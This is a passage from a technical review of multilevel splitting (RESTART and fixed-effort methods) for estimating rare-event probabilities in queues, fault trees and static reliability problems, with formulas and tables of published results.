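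Replacing $\mu$ by $1/\mu$ swaps the two sums, so making half the ideal number of copies wastes exactly as much computing as making double. In the $10^{-6}$ example, making 5 or 20 copies instead of 10 multiplies the computing needed for a given precision by 3.4. For $10^{-12}$, the factor is 57.

Glasserman and colleagues tested the theory on a queueing network. Ordinary jobs arrive at a server, which interrupts them whenever a single priority job returns from a second server. The rare event is that 40 ordinary jobs accumulate before the system next empties. Its probability is $5.68 \times 10^{-13}$, which they calculated exactly by solving a system of linear equations. With a threshold at every second job, the ideal number of copies was 4.1. Each run took about 500 seconds and also gave an estimate for a queue of 20.

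| Copies | Estimate for 20 jobs | Relative error | Estimate for 40 jobs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.35 \times 10^{-7}$ | ±11.5% | 0 | – |
| 3 | $5.98 \times 10^{-7}$ | ±3.5% | $5.44 \times 10^{-13}$ | ±15.7% |
| 4 | $5.83 \times 10^{-7}$ | ±3.5% | $5.49 \times 10^{-13}$ | ±5.0% |
| 5 | $5.76 \times 10^{-7}$ | ±9.7% | $5.40 \times 10^{-13}$ | ±10% |
| 6 | $5.21 \times 10^{-7}$ | ±31% | $4.92 \times 10^{-13}$ | ±33% |
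| 7 | $1.58 \times 10^{-6}$ | ±130% | $1.52 \times 10^{-12}$ | ±131% |
| Exact value | $5.96 \times 10^{-7}$ | | $5.68 \times 10^{-13}$ | |

With two copies per threshold, the program gave a usable estimate for 20 jobs but never reached 40 jobs. With seven, the error was already 130% at 20 jobs and hardly changed beyond that, because it was caused by too few families. In a second version of the network, with a slower second server, the program completed 490,000 starting trajectories with five copies but only 1,150 with eight.

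Rounding the number of copies can do similar damage. In the second version, with a threshold at every job, the ideal number was 2.33. Rounding down to two shrank each generation by about 14%, and after forty thresholds only about one trajectory was left for every thousand started. The relative error was ±20%. When the program instead chose at random, making three copies with probability 0.33 and two otherwise, the error fell to ±6.3%, so rounding had required about ten times as much computation for the same precision. The random choice adds only about 7% to the variance. MCNP handles fractional importance ratios the same way.

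The paper gives the estimate from the rounded run as $2.05 \times 10^{-16}$, about a tenth of the true value of $2.02 \times 10^{-15}$. The exponent may be a misprint, because the formulas above predict roughly the increase in error that the researchers saw, but not an estimate this far below the true value.

A wrong number of copies matters more for rarer events. In the same network, the ideal number gave an error of ±5.9% for 40 jobs and ±12% for 80 jobs. With 23% too many copies, the errors were ±12% and ±107%. With 24% too few, the run for 80 jobs gave $1.32 \times 10^{-30}$ with an error of ±57%, but the true probability is $5.40 \times 10^{-30}$, about four times the estimate and far outside the stated range. A run with too few copies can look more accurate than it is, because the rare families that would have raised both the estimate and its reported error have not appeared.

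### How far apart to put the thresholds

For a given rare-event probability $\gamma$, choosing $p$ also determines the number of thresholds, since $p^k = \gamma$. Substituting $k = \ln\gamma/\ln p$ into the product of relative variance and work gives

$$\frac{k^2(1-p)}{p} = (\ln\gamma)^2 \cdot \frac{1-p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}.$$

The first factor depends only on how rare the event is, and the second only on the spacing of the thresholds. The table gives the second factor for several values of $p$, along with the work needed to estimate a probability of $10^{-6}$ with a relative error of 10%. The values are calculated without rounding the number of thresholds to a whole number.

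| Probability of reaching the next threshold | Copies | Thresholds for $10^{-6}$ | Spacing factor | Segments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 19.9 | 2.08 | 39,700 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 8.6 | 1.54 | 29,500 |
| $e^{-2}$, or 0.135 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 1.60 | 30,500 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 1.70 | 32,400 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.6 | 2.12 | 40,400 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 4.67 | 89,100 |

Lagnoux found that the work is least when the probability $p$ of reaching the next threshold is about 1/5, with five copies. The 1994 advice for RESTART was $e^{-2}$. Garvels and Kroese derived the same value by treating $1-p$ as one, which simplifies the algebra and reduces efficiency by only about 3%. The 1951 rule of splitting in two takes 35% more work than the best choice. The minimum is flat enough that any convenient $p$ between 0.05 and 0.5 will do, as long as the number of copies matches it. At $p = 0.01$ the work only triples,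 whereas doubling the number of copies at fixed thresholds can multiply it by 57.

These figures assume that every segment takes the same amount of computation. If a segment takes $1/p$ units, because trajectories need longer to reach a more distant threshold, Lagnoux's best probability rises to about 0.52, with two copies. For a fair random walk, a segment takes $1/p - 1$ units, and there is no best spacing because closer thresholds are always better. Similarly, close thresholds in RESTART keep retrials short. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that by 2002 the Villén-Altamiranos had changed their advice to a probability of 1/2 and two copies, the same numbers as in the 1951 rule.

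The same four researchers had shown in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: Analysis of Simple Cases* (1996) that each threshold should also be equally hard to reach from the one before. With the number of copies matched to each stage, the work-normalised relative variance is the sum of the $1-p_i$ multiplied by the sum of the $1/p_i$. For a probability of 1/100, two stages of 0.1 give $1.8 \times 20 = 36$. Stages of 0.5 and 0.02 give $1.48 \times 52$, or about 77, so the uneven spacing more than doubles the work.

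Thresholds usually have to be unevenly spaced to make every stage equally hard. L'Ecuyer and colleagues, for example, simulated a process that random shocks push away from zero while a force pulls it back, and the force grows in proportion to the distance from zero. They wanted to estimate the probability that the process reaches 4 before it returns to zero. After some preliminary runs, they placed the first three of their fourteen thresholds about 0.62 apart and the last two only 0.15 apart, because the pull is much stronger near 4.

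Some systems have too few intermediate states for useful thresholds. For example, a very reliable machine may fail when two components are broken at once, but the first is almost always repaired before another breaks. If failure takes two successive steps, each with probability 1/10,000, the formula gives about 4 million segments for a relative error of 10%. That is far fewer than direct simulation needs, but about 76 times as many as splitting would need if the user could divide the same probability into stages of 1/5. The work also grows in proportion to the components' reliability. L'Ecuyer and colleagues conclude that splitting cannot be made efficient for such systems and that importance sampling is a better choice.

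### Fixing the effort instead of the copies

The methods described so far use fixed splitting, in which each arrival at a threshold produces a set number of copies and the size of the population varies. Garvels and Kroese proposed fixed effort in 1998. The user sets the number of trajectories to run from each threshold, and the program makes enough copies of the arrivals to reach that number.

Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, illustrate it with two intermediate thresholds and five trajectories per stage. Two of the first five reach the first threshold. The program starts five new trajectories from those two saved states, and three reach the second threshold. It starts five more from those three states, and two of them reach the rare event. The estimate is

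$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{5} = 0.096.$$

The estimate is unbiased, for the same reason as in fixed splitting. After the first stage, the two arrivals have a weight of 1/5 each, and the five new trajectories split the total of 2/5 equally, so each has a weight of 2/25. The number of copies depends on how many trajectories succeeded, which is known before any copy moves. As in fixed splitting, a run in which no trajectory survives a stage counts as an estimate of zero.

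When five new trajectories must start from two saved states, it is better to start two from each and choose at random which state gets the fifth. If the program instead draws a state at random for each trajectory, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five start from the same state. Garvels and Kroese proved that spreading the restarts evenly gives a lower variance in a two-stage calculation, and they confirmed this experimentally with more stages. They simulated a production line of three machines, two of which can break down, with a buffer after each of the first two machines. The second buffer overflows before emptying with probability about $7.9 \times 10^{-6}$. In runs of about a minute, even restarts gave a relative error of 0.70% and random ones 0.77%, compared with 1.5% for an importance sampling method and 11% for direct simulation. Garvels and Kroese warn against concluding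 from this one case that splitting is generally better than importance sampling.

Fixed splitting and fixed effort differ most when the thresholds are badly chosen. If a stage turns out harder than expected, fixed splitting has fewer trajectories in every later stage, while fixed effort restores the full number at the next threshold. The population under fixed effort therefore cannot explode or gradually dwindle, although the restored copies may descend from very few survivors. For two queues in series, where the second was busier, Garvels and Kroese found that fixed splitting needed 1.5 times as much computing as fixed effort for the same precision at a probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-6}$, and 1.8 times as much at $1.16 \times 10^{-18}$.

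Fixed splitting has the advantage in theory if the number of copies is exactly right. With $n$ trajectories at each of $m$ stages, and treating the stages as independent, the relative variances are

$$\text{fixed splitting: } \frac{m(1-p)}{np}, \qquad \text{fixed effort: } \left(1 + \frac{1-p}{np}\right)^m - 1.$$

In fixed splitting, $n$ is only the expected number of trajectories at the later stages. For twenty stages of probability 1/10 with 1,000 trajectories per stage, the difference is negligible, with values of 0.18 for fixed splitting and 0.20 for fixed effort. With only 100 per stage, the values are 1.8 and 4.6, so fixed effort needs a reasonably large population when there are many stages. L'Ecuyer and colleagues found the two methods about equally efficient in their experiments on the interest-rate process. They still recommend fixed effort for most purposes, because nobody knows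 the ideal number of copies in a real problem.

Fixed effort needs more memory than fixed splitting. With fixed splitting, as in RESTART, the program stores at most one state per threshold. With fixed effort, it can't calculate how many copies to make until a whole stage is finished, so it has to store the state of every trajectory that reaches the threshold. If a simulator's state takes up 10 megabytes and 10,000 trajectories reach a threshold, fixed effort needs 100 gigabytes, compared with 200 megabytes for fixed splitting with twenty thresholds.

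Fixed effort also requires every trajectory to have a definite end, so that each stage finishes. It would therefore need independent cycles to estimate the long-run fraction of time spent in a rare state. Budde and colleagues note that these cycles are hard to arrange when failure and repair times are not exponentially distributed, and they use RESTART to estimate this fraction.

### Pilot runs

The right number of copies depends on $p$, which the user does not know but can estimate with a short pilot run, often on an easier version of the problem. In the first queueing network above, the probability of reaching 20 jobs is $5.96 \times 10^{-7}$ over ten thresholds. Its tenth root is 0.239, and the reciprocal of that gives 4.2 copies, close to the 4.1 that Glasserman and colleagues calculated from the probability for 40 jobs. Because of the tenth root, an estimate for 20 jobs that was wrong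 by a factor of two would change the number of copies by only about 7%. Using an easier version works when later stages resemble earlier ones, as they do in a queue with steady arrivals. It would give misleading results in the interest-rate example if the thresholds were evenly spaced.

Budde and colleagues let a program choose both the thresholds and the number of copies. Their models are fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. An importance function gives each state a whole number that rises as more components fail. The program runs $N$ pilot simulations from the initial state and counts how many reach the next higher value. If fewer than half do, that value becomes a threshold. The program then runs $N$ more simulations from the states reached there, and repeats this for higher values. If $K$ out of $N$ pilot simulations get from one threshold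 to the next, it sets the number of copies to $N/K$, rounded up.

Rounding up the number of copies is safe only over a few thresholds. With a success rate of 0.43, $N/K$ is 2.33 and the program makes three copies. The expected population then grows by 29% at each threshold, and by more than 20,000-fold over forty thresholds. Choosing randomly between two and three copies would prevent this.

A bad pilot run makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the user fixes the thresholds and the number of copies before the main run and leaves the pilot's results out of the final average. Garvels and Kroese see an advantage in fixed effort because it needs no pilot to set the number of copies. A pilot is still useful with fixed effort for placing the thresholds.

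### Ending trajectories that fall back

In a stable queue, most trajectories that start from a high threshold fail, and the program has to follow each one until the queue empties. The higher the threshold, the longer this takes. Many programs therefore stop a trajectory once it has fallen a distance $d$ below its starting point and count it as a failure.

Glasserman and colleagues used a distance of ten jobs in the experiments above. To measure the benefit, they repeated some runs without the cutoff. For 80 jobs, the cutoff reduced the average trajectory length from 75 steps to 17 and let the program complete 3.4 times as many starting trajectories in the same time. The relative error fell from 22% to 12% for 80 jobs and from 8.0% to 5.9% for 40 jobs.

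The cutoff makes the estimate too low, because some of the discarded trajectories would have recovered. The 1996 paper gives the exact loss for a single queue with a threshold at every length. At a load of 50%, a trajectory at a high threshold reaches the next one with a probability of almost exactly 1/2. A cutoff five customers below reduces this to 0.492. This 1.6% shortfall accumulates over the stages, so an estimate for 20 customers comes out about 19% too low. With a cutoff ten below, the estimate is only 0.4% too low for 20 customers and 2% too low for 50.

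The loss is much larger in a busier queue, which climbs back more often after a long fall. At a load of 80%, the same formula shows that a cutoff of ten customers makes an estimate for 50 customers 57% too low. The reported relative error does not reflect this bias, and running more trajectories does not reduce it. Repeating the calculation with a larger $d$ is a simple check, since the estimate should not rise noticeably if the original cutoff was large enough.

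Russian roulette saves much of the same work without bias. L'Ecuyer and colleagues apply it at each level that a falling trajectory crosses, with survival probability $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of copies the program made at that level on the way up. They split any survivor that climbs to the next threshold into copies of normal weight. When $r = 3$, for example, a less noisy variant keeps every third falling trajectory instead of keeping each one with probability 1/3. The program must then choose at random whether to start with the first, second or third, because otherwise it would always discard the first one to fall, and a trajectory's chance of survival would depend on its history.

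In the interest-rate example, roulette cut the work by a factor of 4.3 but raised the variance by a factor of 1.4, making the calculation about three times more efficient. When the researchers moved the target from 4 to 6, which lowered the probability from $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.2 \times 10^{-18}$, roulette made the calculation eight to ten times more efficient.

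## Choosing what the thresholds measure

A splitting run can make the right number of copies and still go badly wrong if its thresholds measure the wrong quantity. Glasserman and colleagues showed this in 1999 with two queues in series, where customers are served at the first queue, then at the second, and then leave. The rare event is that the second queue reaches a given length before the whole system next empties. The obvious measure of progress is the length of the second queue, so the researchers set a threshold at every increase of two customers in that queue and made four copies at each threshold.

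The load of a server is the fraction of time it is busy, and the server with the highest load is the bottleneck. The second server had a load of 50% throughout, and the first had either 25% or 75%. Each run took about 1,000 seconds.

| Bottleneck | Target length | True probability | Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second server | 20 | $1.27 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | ±2.4% |
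| Second server | 60 | $1.16 \times 10^{-18}$ | $1.10 \times 10^{-18}$ | ±9% |
| Second server | 100 | $1.05 \times 10^{-30}$ | $9.73 \times 10^{-31}$ | ±20% |
| First server | 20 | $3.82 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.85 \times 10^{-6}$ | ±3.9% |
| First server | 60 | $3.47 \times 10^{-18}$ | $9.61 \times 10^{-19}$ | ±73% |
| First server | 100 | $3.16 \times 10^{-30}$ | $7.85 \times 10^{-32}$ | ±188% |

The method works when the second server is the bottleneck. When the first server is the bottleneck, the estimate for a length of 100 is 40 times too low, and even the top of its stated range is 14 times too low. At a length of 20, the estimates look accurate in both cases, so a user who tested the program only on an easy case would not notice the problem.

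### The route to a long second queue

Suppose that one customer arrives per unit of time on average. At loads of 75% and 50%, the first server can handle 4/3 customers per unit of time and the second can handle 2. Even when the first server is always busy, it normally sends on fewer customers than the second can handle. The second queue can grow to 100 only if the first server works unusually fast for a long time, which requires a long queue of its own.

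Running the network backwards in time shows how large the first queue gets before the rare event. The reversed network is also two queues in series, but customers enter at the second queue and leave from the first. The reversed path starts at the rare event, with 100 customers in the second queue and almost none in the first. The second server passes 2 customers per unit of time to the first queue while 1 arrives, so the second queue takes 100 units to empty. The first server removes 4/3 customers per unit, so by then the first queue has grown to about 67. It takes another 200 units to drain.

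In forward time, the first queue therefore most likely builds up slowly to 67 customers, then drains into the second queue and fills it. On this route, the first queue still holds about 33 customers when the second reaches 50. But the first queue is that long only about one time in 13,000 ($0.75^{33}$), so nearly all the trajectories that reach the threshold at 50 do so with few customers in the first queue.

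Those trajectories are much less likely to reach 100. An approximate calculation that ignores constant factors gives a trajectory with an empty first queue a chance of about $10^{-17}$ of going from 50 to 100. With 33 customers in the first queue, the chance is about $10^{-11}$. The average over all arrivals at 50 is $9 \times 10^{-16}$, and almost all of it comes from the few with a long first queue, but the program spends nearly all its effort on copies of trajectories with shorter ones.

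### Unbiased, but almost always too low

The estimator is still unbiased. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 contain no trajectory of the important kind and each give one fortieth of the true probability. The remaining run must then give about 98 times the true probability for the average to be right. Such runs occur because the program makes four copies at each of 25 thresholds between 50 and 100, so a single arrival with 33 customers in the first queue leads to about 15,000 successes on average, all with the same ancestor.

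A single run will almost certainly give one of the 99 low estimates. The reported error is calculated from the same trajectories, so it will usually be too small as well. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese call this "apparent bias" in *On the importance function in splitting simulation* (2002).

### The ideal importance function

Garvels and his co-authors concluded that the importance function gives the smallest variance when all states on the same threshold have the same probability of reaching the rare event. The stages are then independent, and it makes no difference which arrivals the program copies.

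Let $h(x)$ be the probability of reaching the event from state $x$, and let $\gamma$ be its value at the starting state. For $k$ equally difficult stages, the ideal importance function is

$$f(x) = k\left(1 - \frac{\ln h(x)}{\ln \gamma}\right).$$

It is 0 at the start, where $h = \gamma$, and $k$ at the event, where $h = 1$. Each whole number in between is a threshold.

Anyone who knew $h$ for every state would already know its value at the starting state, which is the probability the simulation is meant to estimate.

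A rough approximation to $h$ is still useful because the formula depends on the logarithm of $h$. With a success probability of 1/5 per stage, a factor-of-two error in $h(x)$ misplaces a state by less than half the distance between thresholds.

### Simulating backwards from the event

Garvels and colleagues estimate $h$ by simulating the network in reverse. Their program starts at the edge of the rare event, runs backwards until the system empties, and records the states it passes through. Every forward path from a state $x$ to the event corresponds to a backward path from the event to $x$. The ratio of the two paths' probabilities depends only on how often the system visits the two end states in the long run, so the program can convert the backward counts into estimates of $h(x)$.

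Simulating the system backward requires the long-run probability of every state. Simple formulas give these probabilities for Jackson networks, in which customers arrive independently and service times are exponentially distributed. The simulation also requires information about which states the system is usually in when it enters the rare event. The researchers use the long-run probabilities of the states along the rare event's edge instead. This makes the backward simulation unsuitable for estimating $\gamma$ itself, but good enough for placing thresholds.

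For two queues in series, they could calculate $h$ exactly and use it to test the method. They tried nine combinations of service rate and target length, with probabilities from about $10^{-24}$ to $10^{-52}$. In their tabulated results, thresholds based on the exact $h$ needed 33 to 9,200 times less computing for a given precision than thresholds based on the second queue's length. With $h$ estimated backwards, the factor was 7 to 1,150. Their text gives a lower range for the exact $h$, 2 to 200. The largest ratios are doubtful because they depend on error estimates from the runs with poor thresholds. An importance sampling method did better than either version.

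With three queues, $h$ could no longer be calculated exactly, and there were so many states that the backward estimates were noisy. These estimates had to be smoothed to keep a trajectory's importance from jumping erratically from one step to the next. The saving grew from a factor of 8 at a probability of $10^{-7}$ to about 370 at $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

### Conditions from large-deviations theory

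Large-deviations theory describes how quickly an event's probability shrinks as the event becomes more extreme, and the route by which it is then most likely to happen. In *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998), Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues used the theory to show that the thresholds must be consistent with this route. They also found that splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency even when the thresholds meet this condition.

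Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis*, found a more exact condition. Let $n$ measure how extreme the event is, for example the target length of a queue, and measure all queue lengths as fractions of $n$. Suppose that the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-nJ(x,y)}$. Write the number of copies that the program makes of a trajectory on its way from $x$ to the event as $e^{nV(x)}$. The number of trajectories stays under control if and only if

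$$V(x) - V(y) \le J(x,y)$$

for every pair of states, with $V$ no greater than zero at the event. Mathematicians call such a function a subsolution. The inequality means that the program must never multiply a trajectory by more than the improbability of what it has just done. If it does, the number of copies grows exponentially. Among functions that satisfy the condition, the best are those for which $V$ at the starting state is as large as possible.

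The condition explains a failure reported in the 1998 paper. The event there was both queues reaching length $n$ at the same time, and the thresholds were set on the length of the shorter queue. Suppose one customer arrives per unit of time, the first server handles 3 and the second handles 2. When the first queue is long, the second grows on average, because it receives 3 customers per unit of time and loses 2. The simulation nevertheless makes six copies each time the shorter queue gains a customer. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano estimate from the published results that this choice multiplied the computing time by 1,600 even at $n = 10$.

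Dean and Dupuis replaced the shorter queue's length with a weighted sum of both queues. A customer counts $\ln 3$ in the first queue and $\ln 2$ in the second, where each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of that queue's service rate to the arrival rate. For $n = 30$, they estimated a probability of $2.64 \times 10^{-23}$ as $2.66 \times 10^{-23}$, with a relative error of about 2%, in 11 minutes. So the poor results of 1998 were due to the choice of thresholds, not splitting itself.

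They also found that making slightly fewer copies than the theory allows can improve efficiency. In another test, the event was the two queues together reaching 50 customers. Multiplying the importance function by 0.93 raised the relative error from 5% to 8% but cut the computing time from 95 seconds to 11, which made the calculation about 3.4 times more efficient.

Blanchet, Leder and Shi (2010) show in *Analysis of a Splitting Estimator for Rare Event Probabilities in Jackson Networks* that, for a fixed relative error, the work such a scheme needs grows no faster than $n^{2\beta+1}$, where $n$ is the target length and $\beta$ is the number of bottlenecks. With one bottleneck, doubling the target length roughly squares the probability but multiplies the work by at most about 8. With two equally loaded bottlenecks, it multiplies the work by at most about 32.

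Finding a subsolution takes some mathematics, but it is easier than finding $h$. In *Splitting Algorithms for Rare Events of Semimartingale Reflecting Brownian motions*, Leder, Liu and Wang (2019) studied a continuous approximation to busy queueing networks. They constructed a subsolution for a broad class of cases and proved that splitting with it is stable and better than direct simulation, even though nobody has a complete solution for the model's most likely routes when there are three or more queues.

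### Weights for queueing networks

The Villén-Altamiranos came to a similar answer by trial runs. They took two queues in series with loads of 50% and 33%, in which the first server is the bottleneck, and defined importance as the length of the second queue plus $a$ times the length of the first. For a target length of 20, they timed five values of $a$:

| Weight of the first queue, $a$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
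|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time in seconds | 48 | 23 | 15 | 27 | 70 |

Any value of $a$ between 0.5 and 0.7 is within a factor of two of the best. With $a = 0.6$, the simulation took 7 minutes to estimate a probability of about $10^{-29}$ and 200 minutes to estimate one of about $10^{-67}$, each to within 10%.

They later replaced the trial runs with a formula, $a = \ln\rho_1/\ln\rho_2$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the loads. It gives 0.63 here and works slightly better than 0.6. Dean and Dupuis's weights have exactly the same ratio, although they derived them in a different way. In a Jackson network, the long-run probability of finding $n_1$ customers in the first queue and $n_2$ in the second is proportional to

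$$\rho_1^{\,n_1}\rho_2^{\,n_2} = \rho_2^{\,n_2 + a n_1},$$

so these thresholds join states that are equally rare. A trajectory gets copies for doing something improbable, whichever queue it happens in. For the loads in the 1999 counterexample, $a$ is 0.42. A state with 33 customers in the first queue and 50 in the second then ranks with one that has 64 in the second alone, so the program no longer neglects the trajectories that matter.

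In *Importance functions for restart simulation of general Jackson networks*, Villén-Altamirano (2010) derived weights for larger networks with any arrangement of queues. He chose them so that states with only one occupied queue have about the same importance, whichever queue it is. To keep the formula manageable, he counted only queues from which a customer can reach the target queue in one or two moves.

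In a test with seven queues and a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-34}$, the simulation took 9.6 minutes with this two-move limit, 7.5 minutes when he also included the more distant queues, and 518 minutes when he counted only the target and the queues one move away. The two-move limit slows the simulation more when every customer must pass through every queue. With six queues in series and a lightly loaded last server, giving some weight to the distant queues reduced the time from 30 minutes to 10.

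Choosing an importance function can be easier for a large system than for a small one. The Villén-Altamiranos describe a three-stage ATM switch in which the length of the target buffer alone worked well. A cell waiting in the second stage could go on to any of 64 buffers in the third, so the queue lengths in the earlier stages did little to predict how any particular third-stage buffer would fill. Using the target queue's length alone is most risky where one part of the system feeds directly into another, as in the two-queue system, where every customer in the first queue must join the second.

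The formulas assume exponentially distributed service times. When they were used unchanged for three queues in series with more regular service times, the simulation took over a day if each server was less busy than the one before it. Reducing the weights of the first two queues cut this to 22 minutes. *Rare event simulation of non-Markovian queueing networks using RESTART method* (Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano, 2013) proposes a more systematic correction, which replaces each server's load with the load of an exponential queue that has a similar distribution of lengths. The later *Network simulator using the RESTART method* (Villén-Altamirano) presents a program that uses the formulas to calculate a network's importance function and also suggests thresholds and numbers of retrials.

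### Components that fail and are repaired

The number of failed components is an imperfect measure of how close a system is to breaking down, because some failures matter more than others. The Villén-Altamiranos give the example of a network of eight links that must keep two points connected. Four pairs of links can each disconnect the points by failing together, and so can eight sets of three. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. Link 1 belongs to two of the pairs, so once it has failed, one more failure can be enough to disconnect the points. Link 2 belongs only to sets of three, so if it fails first, at least two more links must fail.

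Their importance function therefore depends on the cut set that is closest to failing completely. The importance is $c - o$, where $c$ is the size of the smallest cut set and $o$ is the smallest number of components still working in any cut set. The importance is 1 after link 1 fails and 0 after link 2 fails.

In this network, $c$ is 2, so only one threshold fits before the system fails. L'Ecuyer and colleagues had argued that this lack of intermediate steps makes splitting unsuitable for highly reliable systems. The Villén-Altamiranos reply that they have estimated failure probabilities as low as $10^{-16}$ with reasonable effort. In one example, they estimated a probability of about $10^{-11}$ for a network of 56 links whose smallest cut set has four links, which allows three thresholds.

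Both sides can be right, because the number of steps makes so much difference. By the formula for equal stages in the previous section, a probability of $10^{-11}$ takes about 900,000 trajectory segments for a relative error of 10% if the system fails in four steps. If it fails in two, it takes about 126 million. Splitting is a reasonable choice for a system with a lot of redundancy and a poor one for a system that two faults can bring down. (If each link is simply up or down and time plays no part, there is no trajectory to split, and the method has to take a different form.)

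Listing the cut sets of a large system is laborious. Budde and colleagues let a program derive the importance function from a fault tree, which engineers often draw up anyway. A component, at the bottom of the tree, has importance 1 if it has failed and 0 otherwise. The program then works upwards, calculating the importance of each gate (a point where failures combine) from that of its inputs:

| Gate | Fails when | Importance |
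|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs fail | Sum over the inputs |
| OR | Any input fails | Largest of the inputs |
| Voting | At least $k$ inputs fail | Sum of the $k$ largest |
| Spare | The main component fails and no spare is available | Sum over the inputs, or the maximum once the gate has failed |
| Priority AND | The inputs fail from left to right | Left input plus right input, or minus it if the right one failed first |

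Before combining the inputs, the program divides each by its largest possible value, so that every input counts as a fraction of the way to failure. It then multiplies the result by a constant to get whole numbers. For example, a small railway signalling system fails when its high-voltage cabinet, its relay cabinet and the spare relay cabinet have all failed. Losing the high-voltage cabinet adds 2 to the importance and losing either relay cabinet adds 1, so the system fails at 4. Without the division, losing the high-voltage cabinet would add no more than losing one relay cabinet.

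The researchers tested the method on 26 trees with many kinds of failure and repair times. They gave each algorithm the same computing time, repeated every calculation ten times and compared the widths of the confidence intervals. For the more failure-prone systems, direct simulation sometimes matched or beat splitting. Splitting did better when the fraction of time spent failed was below about $10^{-5}$. In one tree, where this fraction was about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, direct simulation produced no usable interval in ten attempts of three hours each, while RESTART with two copies per threshold produced a usable interval in five of its ten attempts. The function also worked on a model of railway cabinets with about $7 \times 10^{73}$ possible states, far too many for any method that has to list them.

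Choosing the number of copies automatically was less successful. The procedure that uses pilot runs to set a separate number for each threshold gave no usable interval in any test of whether a system fails within a given time. It often chose too few copies to reach the next threshold, or so many that the overhead was excessive. Fixed numbers did better, but the best number varied from tree to tree with no clear pattern.

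The function also leaves out how often each component fails. In one of the test trees, a data bus fails about 14,500 times as often as a memory unit, but only their positions in the tree affect their importance. The pilot runs partly compensate by placing thresholds according to how often trajectories reach them, but they can't separate two states with the same importance value. Budde and colleagues suggest including failure rates in the function. Researchers in statistical model checking are still studying how to measure progress, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* appeared in 2026.

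### How much analysis splitting needs

Glasserman and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their 1999 paper that RESTART "appears to require rather little analysis" of the model. After the experiment with two queues, they concluded at the end of the paper that applying it to systems with several dimensions requires an understanding of how the rare event happens, much as importance sampling does. Garvels and colleagues agree that the two methods need the same information.

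The early impression is right about unbiasedness, since any importance function gives an unbiased estimate, and about a single queue, which has only one sensible measure. In a larger system, the user has to know roughly how the event comes about to get a usable estimate. This knowledge can be less exact for splitting than for importance sampling, as the range of acceptable weights for two queues shows. Dean and Dupuis note that splitting works with a less restrictive kind of subsolution. *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* describes a splitting scheme that needs only a large-deviations analysis, in a setting where importance sampling sometimes needs further corrections.

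A user who is unsure of the importance function can run the calculation with two different ones. Both estimators are unbiased, so a clear disagreement means that at least one run has missed a route to the rare event, more likely the run with the lower estimate. For two queues, comparing $a = 0$ with $a = 0.5$ would be enough. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both runs may have missed the same route.

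## Splitting without a trajectory: adaptive thresholds and Markov chain moves

Many failure problems have no trajectory to split. To estimate how often a bridge would fail, a program draws random loads and material strengths once, then calculates the stresses deterministically. Testing a neural network on a randomly disturbed image works the same way. Thresholds still make sense, because the program can measure how close a sample comes to failure. But a copied sample has the same inputs as the original and so gives the same stresses, whereas a copied neutron gets new random numbers for the rest of its path.

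The program therefore has to change each copy at random while keeping it above the current threshold and keeping the samples as a whole in the right proportions. It does this with a Markov chain move.

### One move, step by step

Suppose that a system has two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its importance is their sum. The current threshold is 2.5. A copied sample has inputs 1.5 and 1.2, which add up to 2.7. The standard move is the Hastings-Metropolis algorithm, which Bachoc, Bachouch and Lenôtre (2014), in *Hastings-Metropolis algorithm on Markov chains for small-probability estimation*, apply in this order:

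1. The program proposes a change by adding a small random amount to each input. Say this gives 1.9 and 0.9.
2. It checks the proposal against the threshold. The new sum is 2.8, so the proposal remains possible. If the sum had been below 2.5, the program would have discarded the proposal and kept the old inputs.
3. It compares how probable the new and old inputs are. The ratio of their densities is

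$$\frac{e^{-(1.9^2+0.9^2)/2}}{e^{-(1.5^2+1.2^2)/2}} \approx 0.69,$$

so the program accepts the proposal with probability 0.69 and otherwise keeps the old inputs. It always accepts a proposal whose ratio is above 1.

A proposal has to pass both tests, so their order does not affect the result. If the system takes an hour to evaluate, comparing the densities first saves time because only the proposals that pass need to be evaluated.

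The move preserves the distribution because it sends equally many samples in both directions between any two states. Let $f$ be the density of the inputs, let $x$ and $y$ be two states above the threshold, and suppose that the program is as likely to propose $y$ from $x$ as $x$ from $y$. Moves from $x$ to $y$ then occur in proportion to

$$f(x)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{f(y)}{f(x)}\right) = \min\big(f(x),\,f(y)\big),$$

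which stays the same when $x$ and $y$ change places. If the samples start in the right proportions, they keep them.

A sample that stays where it is after a rejected proposal still counts. If the program instead kept proposing until one was accepted, samples close to the threshold, where many proposals fail, would become too rare, and the estimate would tend to be too high.

The step size is a compromise, because very small steps leave the copies almost identical to their parents and the program rejects most large steps. Programs usually make several moves per copy. Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2012), in *Dependent Failures in Highly Reliable Static Networks*, make 30, each time choosing a random direction and then a random distance along it.

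### Repair times for a network without time

In static network reliability problems, each link is up or down with a known probability, and the goal is to find the probability that certain points remain connected. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large networks. If two failed links can separate the points, counting failed links gives too few thresholds for splitting, as with repairable systems.

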